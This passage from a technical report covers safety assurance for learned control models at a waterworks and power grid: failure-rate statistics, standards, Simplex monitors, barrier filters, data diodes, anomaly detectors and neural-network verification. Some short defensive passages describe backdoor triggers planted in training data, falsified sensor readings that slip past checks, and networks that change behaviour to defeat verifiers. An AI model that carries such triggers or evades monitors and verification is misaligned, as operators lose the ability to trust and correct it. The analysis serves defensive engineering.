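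The dosing model adjusts the pump every five minutes, or about 105,000 times a year, so it would make about 3.2 billion decisions in 30,000 years. If each decision takes a tenth of a second to compute, one computer would get through them in ten years. A hundred computers, which a small utility could rent, would take about five weeks.

Littlewood and Strigini acknowledged in 2011 that cheap computing had made very long simulated tests feasible. They wrote that the doubt then moves to the test harness (the simulated surroundings) and the test oracle (the means of judging whether each answer is correct). At the waterworks, the simulator has to produce 30,000 years of river conditions from perhaps twenty years of records. It can recombine those records endlessly without ever producing the mud of a thousand-year flood. Checking whether each dose is correct also depends on a formula for how much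 chlorine such mud would use up.

Consecutive readings are also nearly identical, so billions of decisions may contain only thousands of distinct situations. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) shows that more failure-free runs should eventually lower a conservative assessor's confidence if the assessor started with weak evidence and cannot rule out that the tests are related. A plausible explanation is that a very long record without failures suggests the same easy test is being repeated.

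Simulation is still worth the money because it finds many ordinary failures before the water reaches the town. But a test without failures is evidence only of how the system performs on the simulated river, so the operator needs other evidence that the real river behaves the same way.

### Starting from prior evidence

Assessors usually know something about a system before testing it, such as the results of design reviews or the record of an earlier product from the same supplier. Bayesian statistics can combine this knowledge with test results, but normally requires a complete prior distribution, which gives a probability for every possible failure rate. Hardly anyone can justify that much detail. Conservative Bayesian inference requires only what the assessor can defend, such as "I am 90 percent sure that the failure rate is below this value". It then uses whichever prior distribution consistent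 with that statement gives the lowest final confidence.

Zhao and colleagues calculated how much testing self-driving cars would need, given an assessor's prior confidence in their safety. American drivers had about 1.09 fatalities per 100 million miles in 2013. To show with 95 percent confidence that a car is at least as safe, the standard calculation requires 275 million miles without a fatality, which is three divided by the human fatality rate per mile. An assessor who is already 90 percent confident that the car is a hundred times safer than human drivers needs only 69 million. An assessor with just 10 percent confidence in that claim needs 476 million, more than the standard calculation requires.

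When the test has no failures and the rates are small, their result simplifies to

T ≈ ln(19(1 − θ)/θ) / (λ − ε)

Here θ is the prior confidence that the rate is below a very low value ε, and λ is the rate to be shown. At the waterworks, 90 percent prior confidence that the rate is below one overdose in a million years shortens the test from 30,000 years to about 7,500.

The formula also shows that little of the final confidence comes from the test. If θ is already 0.95, the logarithm is zero and no testing is necessary. The assessor's confidence rises only from 90 to 95 percent after 7,500 years of perfect operation. The assessor must begin with 90 percent confidence in a remarkable claim, that the model would cause less than one dangerous overdose in a million years. Littlewood and Strigini made the same point in 1993 with the example of someone who wants a median time to failure of a million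 hours but will test for only a thousand. That person essentially has to believe in the million hours beforehand.

Zhao and colleagues suggest that the prior confidence could come from simple safety equipment that uses no machine learning and can be verified by established engineering methods. Mathematical proof of some of the model's properties might add to it. This is sensible, though much of the confidence would then be in the equipment around the model.

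In *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, Salako and Muhammad (2026) found that test logs that count failures without giving their type can lead to dangerously optimistic claims, even when the assessor tries to use them conservatively. Their example is a vehicle's safety monitor, which can fail by braking needlessly or by missing a danger. A waterworks log should therefore record whether each bad dose was too high or too low, and by how much.

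### What a learned model adds to the problem

The 3/λ rule assumes that the test has the same mix of conditions as real use. This is a demanding assumption for any software, and Littlewood and Strigini pointed out that a program's reliability can vary considerably from one user to another. The assumption is even more demanding for a learned model. Nobody can predict how the model will respond to very cloudy water, so a test without failures on clear water is little evidence of how it will perform during a flood.

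*Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) calculates how much old evidence is worth in new conditions. In its example, a self-driving car with a failure-free winter record then drives in the same city in summer. The share of difficult situations falls from 14 to 9 percent, and the assessor is 90 percent confident that summer is no more dangerous than winter. Even so, 1,000 failure-free winter situations replace only about 120 summer ones. With 200 summer situations already tested, the same winter record raises the assessor's confidence only from 84 to 90 percent, and extending that record would add less and less.

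These numbers come from chosen assumptions, not vehicle data. They also describe the favourable case, in which conditions become easier. A waterworks with a good record from calm years faces harder conditions in a flood, so its assessor could hardly claim 90 percent confidence that floodwater is no more dangerous than clear water.

Retraining changes the system itself. For safety-critical software, Littlewood and Strigini call the possible harm from a bad fix "unbounded", because a repair can introduce a fault worse than the one it removes. A retrained model carries a similar risk, and its new faults may appear in situations the old version handled well. The waterworks loads a new version a few times a year. If a version runs for four months without a dangerous failure, the 3/λ rule supports only the claim that it has fewer than nine a year.

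To reuse the old version's record, an assessor needs grounds for believing that the new version is no worse. Zhao and colleagues also calculated how much more driving this case requires, assuming the old version of their car has driven its 69 million miles without a fatality. An assessor who is 99 percent confident that the new version is no worse needs 19 million more miles, while one who is 80 percent confident needs about 170 million more. On the waterworks' scale, that is roughly 2,000 and 18,500 more years.

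Retraining less often gives a model a longer record, but a model that nobody retrains will probably drift. The operator therefore has to choose between an ageing model with a long record and a fresh one with almost none. Testing before each release helps, if there is time for it. Thapa and colleagues observe that researchers often assume they can evaluate a model offline, whereas infrastructure runs continuously and its operators have limited windows for testing.

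A failure rate also does not measure the risk from attacks. Suppose the dosing model responds with a dangerous overdose to one combination of readings, which occurs by chance once in a billion decisions. At 105,000 decisions a year, that is one overdose in about 9,500 years, very close to the target. An intruder who knows the combination and can falsify the sensor readings can cause the overdose at will. Someone who poisons the training data can even choose a trigger that is unlikely to appear in any test. Longer failure-free operation would not help, because it tests only the inputs that ordinary operation produces, and an attacker can choose others.

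Safety and security call for different evidence. *此安全非彼安全* (Zhao, 2026), an essay arguing that Chinese engineers need separate words for the two, lists failure rates and hazard coverage as typical evidence of safety. Its examples of evidence for security include threat coverage, blocked attack paths and the handling of vulnerabilities.

### How safety standards are responding

IEC 61508 has never relied on testing alone for software; it also prescribes development practices that get stricter as the SIL rises. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the standard recommends statistical testing too, most strongly at SIL 4, although another part of it states that very high reliability is very hard to demonstrate this way. It is unclear how much following the development practices proves. In 2011, Littlewood and Strigini called it "astonishing" that specialists still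 did not agree on what claim about software reliability was justified by following the practices for a given SIL.

Those practices suit software that engineers specify and write line by line. Code reviewers would find little to check in a learned dosing model.

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the IEC addressed this gap in ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report on functional safety and AI from 2024. It offers guidance and sets no requirements. The report divides AI technology into three classes:

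- Class I is technology that engineers can develop and review under existing functional safety standards.
- Class II is technology for which those standards are not enough, but engineers can identify the properties it needs and extra methods for achieving them.
- Class III is technology for which nobody knows a sufficient set of properties and methods.

A short decision tree that an engineer can read might be in Class I. A small neural network with a few sensor inputs might qualify for Class II, and a large language model would probably be in Class III. A second classification describes how closely the AI is involved in safety.

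| Level of use | Role of the AI | Example at a waterworks |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Part of a safety function, and can make its decisions automatically | A model that decides when to stop the pump in an emergency |
| A2 | Part of a safety function, but cannot make its decisions automatically | A model that looks for faults in the trip's sensor |
| B1 and B2 | Used only while engineers develop a safety function, with the same division by automatic decisions | A tool that helps engineers to write the trip's program |
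| C | Outside the safety function, but can affect it indirectly | A dosing model whose errors make the trip act more often |
| D | Outside the safety function and kept from affecting it | A model that predicts unpaid bills |

The right level depends on the hazard as well as the product. For overdoses, the dosing model belongs under C, because the trip protects against them. There is no trip for underdoses, so keeping the water safe depends on the model itself and A1 fits better. The office language model appears to belong clearly under D, unless a technician follows its advice and recalibrates the outlet analyser.

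ISO and the IEC have been preparing a successor, TS 22440, with separate parts for requirements, guidance and examples. Because it is a technical specification, it can contain requirements that an assessor could check a product against.

A third edition of IEC 61508 will replace the one from 2010. Its software part reached the final approval stage on 1 June 2026, according to DPS's *IEC 61508-3 ED3*, a catalogue entry from the Albanian standards body. Genorma's *IEC 61508-5 ED3* gave 13 November 2026 as the planned end of voting on another part. Genorma's *IEC 61508-3 ED3* lists changes to the software part, including clearer requirements for formal methods, which are mathematical techniques for specifying and checking programs. The new text also incorporates an earlier specification on reusing existing software and extends it to the two strictest levels, which could matter to operators who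 buy a product because of its record elsewhere.

An operator who needs SIL 3 protection in the meantime can assign the safety function to conventional equipment, which the 2010 edition already covers, and keep the model at level C. The waterworks has done this for overdoses but would need to add equipment to do it for underdoses.

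## Safety controllers, one-way data links and manual fallback

Engineers can let a learned model set the dose without relying on it for safety if a simpler controller is ready to take over. This is called runtime assurance, and its best-known form is the Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha described in "Using Simplicity to Control Complexity" (2001). According to Crenshaw (2008), Simplex combines two algorithms so that a system keeps the safety of one and gains the features of the other. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) says it was originally meant for testing new controllers on safety-critical systems and updating control software while it was running. A waterworks that loads a new dosing model a few times a year has much the same need.

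### How a takeover works

The AI proposes an action, and a monitor predicts the state the plant would be in afterwards. The monitor then checks whether a simple, separately verified safety controller could still keep the plant within its limits from that state. If it could, the AI's action goes through unchanged; otherwise, the safety controller acts instead.

In symbols, x is the present state of the plant, u is the AI's proposal, and F(x, u) is the predicted next state. S is the set of states from which the safety controller can hold the plant within its limits indefinitely. The switching rule is

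apply u if F(x, u) is in S; otherwise apply the safety controller's action

S is usually smaller than the set of states within the limits. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour, which hasn't hit anything yet but can't brake in time.

The rule works by induction. An accepted proposal always leads to a state in S, so the safety controller can still keep the system safe at the next decision. This argument doesn't depend on how the AI reaches its proposals, so engineers don't have to repeat the verification when they retrain the model. The safety controller can also be much less capable than the AI. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) notes that the two need not provide equivalent functions.

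### One dosing decision

Suppose the waterworks adds a safety controller to guard against underdoses, which its trip does not prevent. Dosed water takes ten minutes to flow through a pipe to the contact tank. The tank mixes the water thoroughly, so every five minutes the outlet residual moves about a sixth of the way towards a value equal to the dose minus the demand. The demand has always been between 0.5 and 2.5 mg/L in the plant's records.

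The safety controller is the conventional controller with its analyser correction switched off. It always doses 3.5 mg/L, which leaves a residual between 1.0 and 3.0 mg/L for any demand between 0.5 and 2.5 mg/L. An engineer can verify this by subtracting the highest and lowest demand from the dose. The monitor has its own chlorine analyser and uses the highest demand on record in its calculations.

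After the storm, the demand is 2.4 mg/L but the model keeps proposing 2.5. At the monitor's assumed demand of 2.5, such a dose leaves nothing. Two doses of 2.5 are already in the pipe and the proposed one would follow them, so the residual could shrink by a sixth three times before the safety controller's higher dose reached the tank:

residual after three steps = (5/6)³ × present residual ≈ 0.58 × present residual

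The present residual must be at least 0.35 mg/L for the later residual to stay above 0.2. Forty minutes after the storm water reaches the tank, the monitor's analyser reads 0.31 mg/L. That is still within the limits, but the projected residual is 0.58 × 0.31 = 0.18 mg/L, which is below the 0.2 minimum. The monitor therefore rejects the proposal, and the safety controller starts dosing 3.5 mg/L. The residual falls to about 0.25 mg/L while the last weak doses leave the pipe, then climbs towards 1.1.

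A fixed minimum dose would be simpler, but to guarantee 0.2 mg/L at the highest demand it would have to be 2.7 mg/L, which is more than the 2.5 mg/L suitable for an ordinary day. The monitor allows the lower dose as long as the tank holds enough chlorine to cover an unexpected rise in demand.

The guarantee depends on the assumptions about demand and mixing. If a flood raised the demand to 3.4 mg/L, the safety controller's dose would leave only 0.1 mg/L. If water moved through the tank without mixing, the outlet reading would not reflect the water still in the tank, and the monitor would need a sensor at the inlet.

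### Correcting a proposal instead of replacing it

A control barrier function allows smaller interventions. Engineers choose a function h(x) that measures the margin to the edge of the safe set. It is positive inside the set and zero at the edge. They then require that

dh/dt ≥ −α(h)

where α is zero when the margin is zero and grows with it. In plain words, the margin may shrink, but the less of it remains, the more slowly it may shrink, and at the edge it may not shrink at all. At every decision, a filter applies the permitted action closest to the AI's proposal.

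For the lower chlorine limit, the margin h is the residual minus 0.2. Let α be 4h per hour, so that a residual of 0.3 mg/L may fall by no more than 0.4 mg/L per hour. If we ignore the delay in the pipe and take the tank's mixing time as half an hour, the condition becomes

dose ≥ highest demand + 0.4 − residual

With a residual of 1.0, the minimum dose is 1.9 mg/L, so the filter allows the model's dose of 2.5. The filter raises the dose to 2.6 at a residual of 0.3 and to 2.7 at 0.2, without the sudden jump to 3.5. Hobbs and colleagues note that this form of the condition works only if the control action directly affects the margin's rate of change. The real plant would need a more elaborate version because of its ten-minute pipe.

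*Robust Koopman Control Barrier Filters for Safe Actor-Critic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that, in a simulation of a cart balancing a pole, a learned controller broke its safety limit in 23 percent of steps without a filter and in none with one. Its performance score hardly changed (88.5 without the filter, 88.6 with it). The result comes from three training runs on a system with simple, well-known physics, so it is weak evidence of how a filter would perform with river water. *Verifiable Model-Free Safety Filters via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) includes a somewhat closer test system, four connected water tanks, but it involves no chemistry.

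A filter that checks only whether a proposal is permissible now may accept one that requires larger corrections later. The method in *Non-Myopic Safety Filtering with Learned Intervention Cost-to-Go* (2026) therefore estimates how much correction will be needed in total later, and may make a small correction early even when the current proposal is permissible.

Specialists disagree about which approach causes less equipment wear. Hobbs and colleagues associate chatter (rapid switching back and forth) with Simplex and say that barrier filters avoid it. In *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) attribute chatter to barrier filters, because small fluctuations near the edge of the safe set can turn the constraint on and off. Both can be right, since the first argument is about the filter's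 mathematics and the second is about noisy conditions. At one decision every five minutes, pump wear from either approach is probably a minor concern.

### What happened on a real robot

Jäger and colleagues built a Simplex system for a delivery robot that has to stay within one metre of its path. Before the robot drove, they calculated the states from which each of two simple steering controllers could recover, which took about 100 minutes of computing per controller. While the robot was driving, its monitor made a decision every 0.05 seconds.

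In 4,000 simulated runs that used the same equations as the calculation, looking one decision ahead was enough, and the robot never strayed more than 0.98 metres. On the physical robot it was not nearly enough. The team drove it around circles of three sizes and injected faults at random, with each safety controller alone and with both together. Adding up the published counts gives:

| Look-ahead | Takeovers | Breaches of the one-metre limit | Largest deviation |
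|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 s | 48 | 27 | 11.4 m |
| 0.25 s | 58 | 36 | 2.3 m |
| 0.5 s | 129 | 3 | 1.1 m |
| 0.75 s | 70 | 0 | 0.7 m |

Jäger and colleagues attribute the difference to physical effects that their equations left out, such as wheel slip and motor delays. They found a safe look-ahead by trial, so the robot's safety in these tests depended on experiment as well as proof. A waterworks would face the same problem if its tank mixed less well than the equations assume.

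The computing itself was cheap. Over 81,749 decisions, the monitor took 0.028 milliseconds on average and 4.1 at worst, out of 50 available.

The longer look-ahead reduces performance because the safety controller takes over sooner. With a look-ahead of 0.75 seconds, the robot never used the outer 30 centimetres of its permitted corridor. At least one takeover, which lasted a single decision, was clearly unnecessary. It happened after the navigation software redrew the path and the monitor miscalculated the curve. There may have been others, since the team injected five to ten faults per test but counted up to 28 takeovers in one test. The paper doesn't distinguish unnecessary takeovers from repeated ones during the same fault, and it gives no overall figure for lost speed or time.

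In a final trial, a neural network that had learned from a human driver steered the robot around an urban test track. Each of the three runs had one takeover, and the longest lasted 1.05 seconds. These interruptions seem minor, although the count excludes takeovers at the start and end of the track, which Jäger and colleagues attribute to discontinuities there.

### The price of needless takeovers

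The waterworks would have needless takeovers too. On a winter day with a demand of only 0.5 mg/L, the right dose for a residual of 1.0 mg/L is 1.5 mg/L. The monitor would reject that dose because it allows for demand jumping to 2.5 mg/L at any moment. Jäger and colleagues made the robot's safe region depend on current conditions, and the same remedy would suit the plant. When the river is clear and cold, the monitor could use a maximum demand of 1.5 mg/L and accept the dose. But the monitor would then have to recognise the conditions correctly. On the robot, a slow estimate of the path's curvature could miss sharp bends, while a fast one reacted to noise and caused false takeovers.

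When the safety controller takes over needlessly at the waterworks, it wastes 1 mg/L of chlorine on top of the ordinary dose of 2.5 mg/L, and people may taste the difference. If it were in charge a tenth of the time, the town would lose a tenth of the saving that justified buying the model.

Pilots may switch off a safety system that takes over needlessly. Hobbs and colleagues describe Auto GCAS, which pulls an F-16 fighter out of a dive when it is about to hit the ground. In May 2016 it rescued a student pilot who had lost consciousness and whose jet had fallen from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. During development, one pilot warned that a single false pull-up would probably make pilots switch the system off. The designers therefore ranked "do no harm" and "do not interfere" above preventing collisions, and had the system wait until an alert pilot would already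 have acted. Operators who get tired of a dosing monitor can bypass it just as easily, so anyone planning to buy one should ask how often it takes over needlessly.

### Multiplying the layers

An independent trip changes how much the model has to prove. Suppose the AI causes 0.1 dangerous overdose proposals a year, or one a decade, and the trip fails once in 1,000 demands, which is the boundary between SIL 2 and SIL 3. If the failures are independent, the rate of dangerous overdoses is

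0.1 × 1/1,000 = 1/10,000 per year

That meets the town's target. By the 3/λ rule, showing a rate of 0.1 a year takes about 30 failure-free years instead of 30,000, and ten similar waterworks could accumulate those in three years. A failure here is a dangerous proposal from the model, so the plant has to log the model's proposals even when another device stops them. Showing the trip's figure takes about 3,000 successful trials. If a technician can run one every ten minutes by feeding the sensor over-chlorinated water, the trials take 500 hours.

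Frequent retraining is still a problem because it limits how long each version runs. Four months of operation supports only a claim of fewer than nine dangerous proposals a year. At nine a year, the trip alone would allow about one overdose every 110 years. Adding a safety controller that failed to stop one dangerous overdose proposal in 100 would bring the rate back to about one every 11,000 years, again only if its failures were independent of the trip's.

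Independence is the weak point of the calculation. Suppose somebody repairing the trip connects it to the same outlet analyser that the model uses. An intruder who holds that reading at 0.3 mg/L now makes the model overdose and blinds the trip as well. Let β be the share of dangerous proposals whose cause also disables the trip, λ the rate of dangerous proposals and p the trip's ordinary failure probability. The overdose rate becomes

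λ × (β + (1 − β) × p)

With β at 1 percent, the overdose rate is 0.1 × (0.01 + 0.99 × 0.001), or about 0.0011 a year. That is one overdose in 910 years, eleven times the earlier rate. A trip ten times more reliable would lower the rate only to one in 990 years, because nearly all the remaining risk comes from the shared causes.

The operator also cannot show from experience that β is small. Showing that fewer than one in 1,000 dangerous proposals disables the trip would require observing about 3,000 dangerous proposals. At one a decade, that would take 30,000 years, the same length of experience that the trip was supposed to make unnecessary.

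Engineers therefore have to design the layers to be independent, then test whether they are. At the waterworks, the trip should have its own sampling point, power supply and hard-wired logic, with no network connection. Its sensor could measure chlorine by an electrical current and the model's analyser by the colour of a dye, so that one contaminant is less likely to distort both readings. Different people should calibrate the two instruments with different reference solutions. A team that did not build the system should then try to defeat two layers with one action, by falsifying each reading in turn, cutting power to a shared cabinet or swapping a reference solution for a wrong one. If one action defeats both layers, they share a cause of failure that the calculation left out.

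Protection equipment must also be designed to handle its own failures. Hobbs and colleagues note that a faulty navigation unit could make Auto GCAS roll an aircraft upside down and pull it into the ground, so the system must not act when a supporting subsystem has failed. The right response to a failed sensor is less obvious in water treatment, because stopping the pump prevents a chemical overdose but causes an underdose.

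### One-way data links

One-way links reduce the routes an attacker can use to reach several layers at once. The strictest kind, a data diode, has a light source at one end of an optical fibre and a light detector at the other. The receiving end has no light source, so no software installed there can send data back through the fibre. A firewall between two IEC 62443 zones relies on software to enforce its rules, so a wrong setting or an unpatched flaw can let through traffic it should block.

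Ordinary network protocols wait for the receiver to confirm each message, but a data diode blocks the reply. Software on the plant's side has to send the confirmation instead, and the sender usually transmits extra data so that the receiver can repair small losses. If a chlorine reading still goes missing, the receiver cannot request it again.

CISA and its partners advise operators to push the data that an AI system needs out of the OT network, without giving the system persistent access back in. For data going to business networks, they recommend one-way transfer and staging areas that the operator audits. At the waterworks, a diode from the historian to the office would let the office language model analyse old readings without an electronic path to the pump. The diode in effect limits the model to advisory authority, although a technician can still act on bad advice at the pump, as in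 the case of the doctored supplier bulletin.

A model that receives plant data through an outward diode can't send commands back, so the dosing model has to run inside the plant, which is good practice anyway. *Towards Efficient and Secure Cloud-Assisted Autonomous Systems*, a review by Ali, Manzoor and colleagues of research from 2012 to 2026, concludes that cloud computing suits slow, data-heavy work such as training, while fast safety loops usually need local control. It lists cloud outages and unsafe model updates among the ways a remote service can disturb a physical process. New versions of the dosing model still have to come in by a separate route, and the outward diode does nothing to make them trustworthy.

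Even this much separation may not be possible in older plants. John Strand, owner of Black Hills Information Security, says in *New report urges stronger OT security as AI-powered attacks threaten critical infrastructure* (2026), an article on the blog The IT Nerd, that some legacy systems cannot be isolated from the rest of the network without serious operational problems.

### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

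The Simplex monitor reacts to the residual, which falls only after weak doses have reached the tank. A detector that flags unfamiliar inputs could act earlier. It compares each new set of readings with the training data, for example by measuring the distance to the nearest past examples, and raises an alarm when that distance exceeds a chosen limit. On the morning of the storm, the cloudiness reading alone might be enough to trigger the alarm.

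The chosen distance trades false alarms against missed cases. CISA and its partners tell operators to know both error rates and to compare the number of false alarms with how often real cases occur. Measured rates from working plants are hard to find, so this example uses invented numbers. The dosing model receives about 105,000 sets of readings a year, and perhaps 120 of them, ten hours' worth, are unfamiliar. A detector that catches 95 percent of these and wrongly flags 1 percent of the rest would raise 114 correct alarms and about 1,050 false ones, so only about one alarm in ten would be real.

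If each alarm called an operator, there would be three false calls a day, and operators would soon stop taking them seriously. If each alarm instead handed the dosing to the safety controller for five minutes, false alarms would take up 88 hours a year, about 1 percent of the time. A detector this inaccurate is close to useless for waking operators but useful for triggering an automatic response that causes little disruption. The waterworks can therefore use a more sensitive setting than a fighter aircraft could.

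Such detectors miss dangerous inputs that look ordinary, including triggers that someone has planted in the training data to escape detection. A check based on chemistry can catch some falsified readings that a range check would accept. The residual cannot exceed the dose, so a reading of 3 mg/L is impossible after a steady dose of 2.5 mg/L. An attacker who knows about the check could falsify the reading to 1.0 mg/L while the model cuts the dose to 1.6 mg/L. The check would accept this because the implied demand of 0.6 mg/L is low but possible. The monitor's separate analyser would still show the true residual.

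### Returning to conventional or manual control

CISA and its partners advise operators to set thresholds for leaving AI control and to include the steps for bypassing or replacing the AI in their safety and incident plans. The plans must also specify when the AI regains control. Hobbs and colleagues distinguish unlatched systems, which return control as soon as the danger has passed, from latched ones, which wait for a further condition such as a person's approval. A waterworks could sensibly use an unlatched takeover for a brief detector alarm. A latched takeover would be better for a low residual, because the cause may be a falsified sensor or a bad model version, and either would still be present when the residual recovered.

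Conventional automation can fail at the same time as the AI, for instance when an intruder has reached the controllers. Staff then have to run the plant by hand. An operator would set the pump to 3.5 mg/L, test the water with a portable kit every hour and adjust the dose. This isn't difficult for someone who has done it recently, but staff get no practice if a model makes every dosing decision. CISA and its partners list the loss of manual skills among the risks of AI. They add that operators who rely on AI can overlook safety-critical information when the AI misses it.

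Many organisations seem unprepared for more than a short interruption. In a survey by the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, only 15 percent of respondents said they could fully sustain manual operation beyond 48 hours. The OT Cyber Coalition cites the figure in its November 2026 report, according to The IT Nerd. The figure is self-reported, and respondents who have never tried manual operation for that long may overestimate what they can do. Some of the other 85 percent could probably still keep essential services going, since the figure counts only those who said they could sustain manual operation fully.

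Staffing is part of the difficulty. Hourly tests for 48 hours fill six eight-hour shifts, which a water authority with one employee can't cover without help from neighbours. A regular exercise would provide evidence, rather than opinion, about how well manual operation works. The waterworks could run by hand for one shift a month, first on calm days and later with a simulated flood, and record how often the residual left its limits and how long the staff took to bring it back.

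### Where no safe stopped state exists

A safety controller needs a safe state into which it can bring the system it controls. A ground vehicle can usually brake to a halt. For aeroplanes, which cannot stop in mid-air, Hobbs and colleagues describe fallbacks that keep them moving safely, such as circling in clear airspace. Spacecraft can move to an orbit that avoids a collision.

A waterworks is somewhere in between. Stopping the pump ends an overdose, but the town still needs disinfected water. The operator could also close the outlet valve and supply the town from a reservoir. If the reservoir holds eight hours of water, the plant has a safe state that lasts eight hours. The operator then has to show in the safety argument that staff can restore proper dosing within that time. This is weaker than the indefinite guarantee in the Simplex rule, but it may be all that an essential service can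 offer.

A power grid cannot be made safe by switching it off, because a total blackout is the accident that the protection should prevent. Generation has to match consumption from second to second, and as a last resort, automatic equipment disconnects some customers to keep the rest supplied. A safety controller for an AI that schedules generators must therefore move the grid to another working state, with conventional frequency control and enough spare capacity to survive the loss of a large power station. The monitor that checks the AI's schedules would have to reject any that used up this spare capacity, even if supply and demand balanced at that moment.

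The fallback also goes out of date. A generator schedule that was safe at 3 a.m. may cause a shortage at 6 p.m., so engineers have to keep recalculating the fallback while the AI is in control. If hundreds of sites use the same model, one bad update could make all their safety controllers take over in the same minute. Each takeover might be correct for its own site, but the sudden combined change could unbalance the grid. Operators would need to simulate such a mass takeover before allowing the model that much control.

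## Mathematical verification of neural networks

A test with no failures is weak evidence about inputs it didn't include, but a mathematical proof can cover every input in a range. A neural-network verifier is software that searches for such a proof, given a network, a set of inputs and a property that the outputs should have. For the waterworks' dosing model, the inputs could be all combinations of readings within the sensors' ranges, and the property could be that the dose never exceeds 4.5 mg/L. As long as the demand is at least 0.5 mg/L, a dose within that limit cannot push the residual above 4 mg/L.

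The verifier returns a proof, a counterexample (an input for which the property fails) or no answer. Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network on it, but a proof is harder to check, so users mostly have to trust the verifier.

### Exact search and bound propagation

Each neuron in a network adds up its weighted inputs and applies a fixed function to the sum. The most common function is ReLU(x), which equals x when x is positive and 0 otherwise. A ReLU neuron is therefore either on or off, and once it is clear which neurons are on, the rest of the calculation is linear.

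Exact search goes through the on/off combinations of a network's neurons and solves a linear problem for each. It always finds the answer eventually, but n neurons can have 2ⁿ combinations, which is about 2 × 10⁹⁰ for 300 neurons. Good solvers can rule out most combinations without examining them, but there is no guarantee that they will do so on a given network.

Bound propagation is much faster. It calculates a range for each neuron from the ranges of the neurons before it, and ends with a range that must contain the output. The simplest version, interval arithmetic, keeps only a lowest and a highest value. Suppose a network computes

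ReLU(x) − ReLU(x), for x between 0 and 1

If a network subtracts two terms that are always equal, its true output is always 0. Interval arithmetic gives each term the range 0 to 1 but treats them as if they could vary separately, so it calculates a lowest possible output of 0 − 1 = −1 and a highest of 1 − 0 = 1. This range is too wide to prove that the output always stays below 0.1, although it does. The method hasn't found a counterexample either, so the result is inconclusive.

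Cutting the input range into pieces tightens the bounds. With x between 0 and 0.5, the bounds shrink to −0.5 and 0.5, and with pieces of width 0.01 they shrink to −0.01 and 0.01. That takes 100 pieces for one input. The dosing model has four inputs, so cutting each input's range into 100 pieces would make 100 million boxes.

Modern verifiers bound each neuron's output with straight lines instead of fixed numbers. If two neurons both compute ReLU(x) and x is between 0 and 1, both outputs equal x, so the verifier finds that their difference is exactly 0. If x can be anywhere between −1 and 1, the neurons may be on or off, and the bounds become looser. The line (x + 1)/2 lies above ReLU(x) throughout this range, and the line x/2 lies below it. The lines are 0.5 apart, so the verifier can show only that the difference is between −0.5 and 0.5. These bounds are tighter than those from intervals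 but still don't prove that the difference is 0. Splitting the range at zero solves the problem, because both neurons are off below zero and on above it, so the difference is 0 in each half.

The strongest tools combine the two methods in a strategy called branch and bound. They calculate quick bounds, split a neuron into its on and off cases where the bounds are too loose, and repeat. *Neural Networks for AC Optimal Power Flow* (Giraud, Nellikkath and colleagues, 2025) explains that this removes every "unknown" with enough computation. If many neurons are undecided, however, the tools can have to check nearly as many cases as exact search.

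### What verifiers can handle

The best-known early result concerns ACAS Xu, a system that advises aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. *Reluplex* (2017), by Guy Katz and colleagues, presented an exact solver and applied it to a prototype of ACAS Xu with 45 networks, each with five inputs and 300 neurons. The solver could handle networks about ten times larger than earlier methods, partly because it delayed splitting neurons into separate cases until necessary. The checks took from seconds to days, and some never finished.

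Verifying the same networks is now routine. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that three tools settled all 186 ACAS Xu questions within the limit of 116 seconds per question. One of them, PyRAT, proved each of the first 45 in under three seconds. A deliberately simple entry, which looked for counterexamples and then used bound propagation without splitting, settled only 92. It proved 54 of the 139 true properties, so most of the proofs needed branch and bound or a similar method.

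The results below are for the winner, alpha-beta-CROWN, on six of the competition's 24 main sets of questions. The time limits are averages where they varied within a set.

| Task of the network | Parameters | Time limit per question | Proofs | Counterexamples | No correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collision avoidance (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | 116 seconds | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Predicting the remaining life of aircraft parts | 60,000 to 262,000 | 6 minutes | 45 | 17 | 0 |
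| Setting generators on a power grid | 4,000 to 680,000 | 10 minutes | 62 | 6 | 1 |
| Image recognition, medium-sized networks | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 100 seconds | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| Image recognition, one large network | 138 million | 20 minutes | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Image recognition, small transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 100 seconds | 123 | 0 | 77 |

A network's size alone does not reliably indicate how hard it is to verify. Some questions about the largest network involve changes to only one pixel, which leave few neurons undecided. The transformers are far smaller but contain functions that are harder to enclose between straight lines, and the organisers had removed the easy questions from the transformer set.

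Over all 24 sets, the winner solved 3,164 of 3,373 questions, or 94 percent. A third of the questions come from one set about a small text classifier, and without it the share is 91 percent. The solved questions include 1,182 in which the winner found a counterexample, which shows that the network lacks the property being checked. For the text classifier, 662 of the 1,080 answers were counterexamples. The competition measures the verifiers' performance, so its scores give little indication of how safe the networks are.

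### When a proof is wrong

Verifiers have bugs like other software. Eight of the 13 tools in the competition gave at least one incorrect result or failed to supply a valid counterexample, including the winner, which did so once. One tool, ACT, claimed proofs for all 200 transformer questions, compared with 123 for the winner. This may be a real advance, but ACT came tenth overall and made errors elsewhere. The designers of the transformer set had also removed most cases with counterexamples, so the set would rarely expose a false proof. Ladner and colleagues hope eventually to require tools to write out their proofs, which a much simpler program could check. Until then, an operator could run two unrelated verifiers on the same question.

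Many verifiers assume exact arithmetic, but computers round after each step, so (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 and 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) can differ in the last digit. *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2020) showed that such errors can invalidate a verifier's guarantee. In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) built networks that detect the order and precision of calculations on the computer where they run and change their behavior accordingly, and every verifier they tested was vulnerable.

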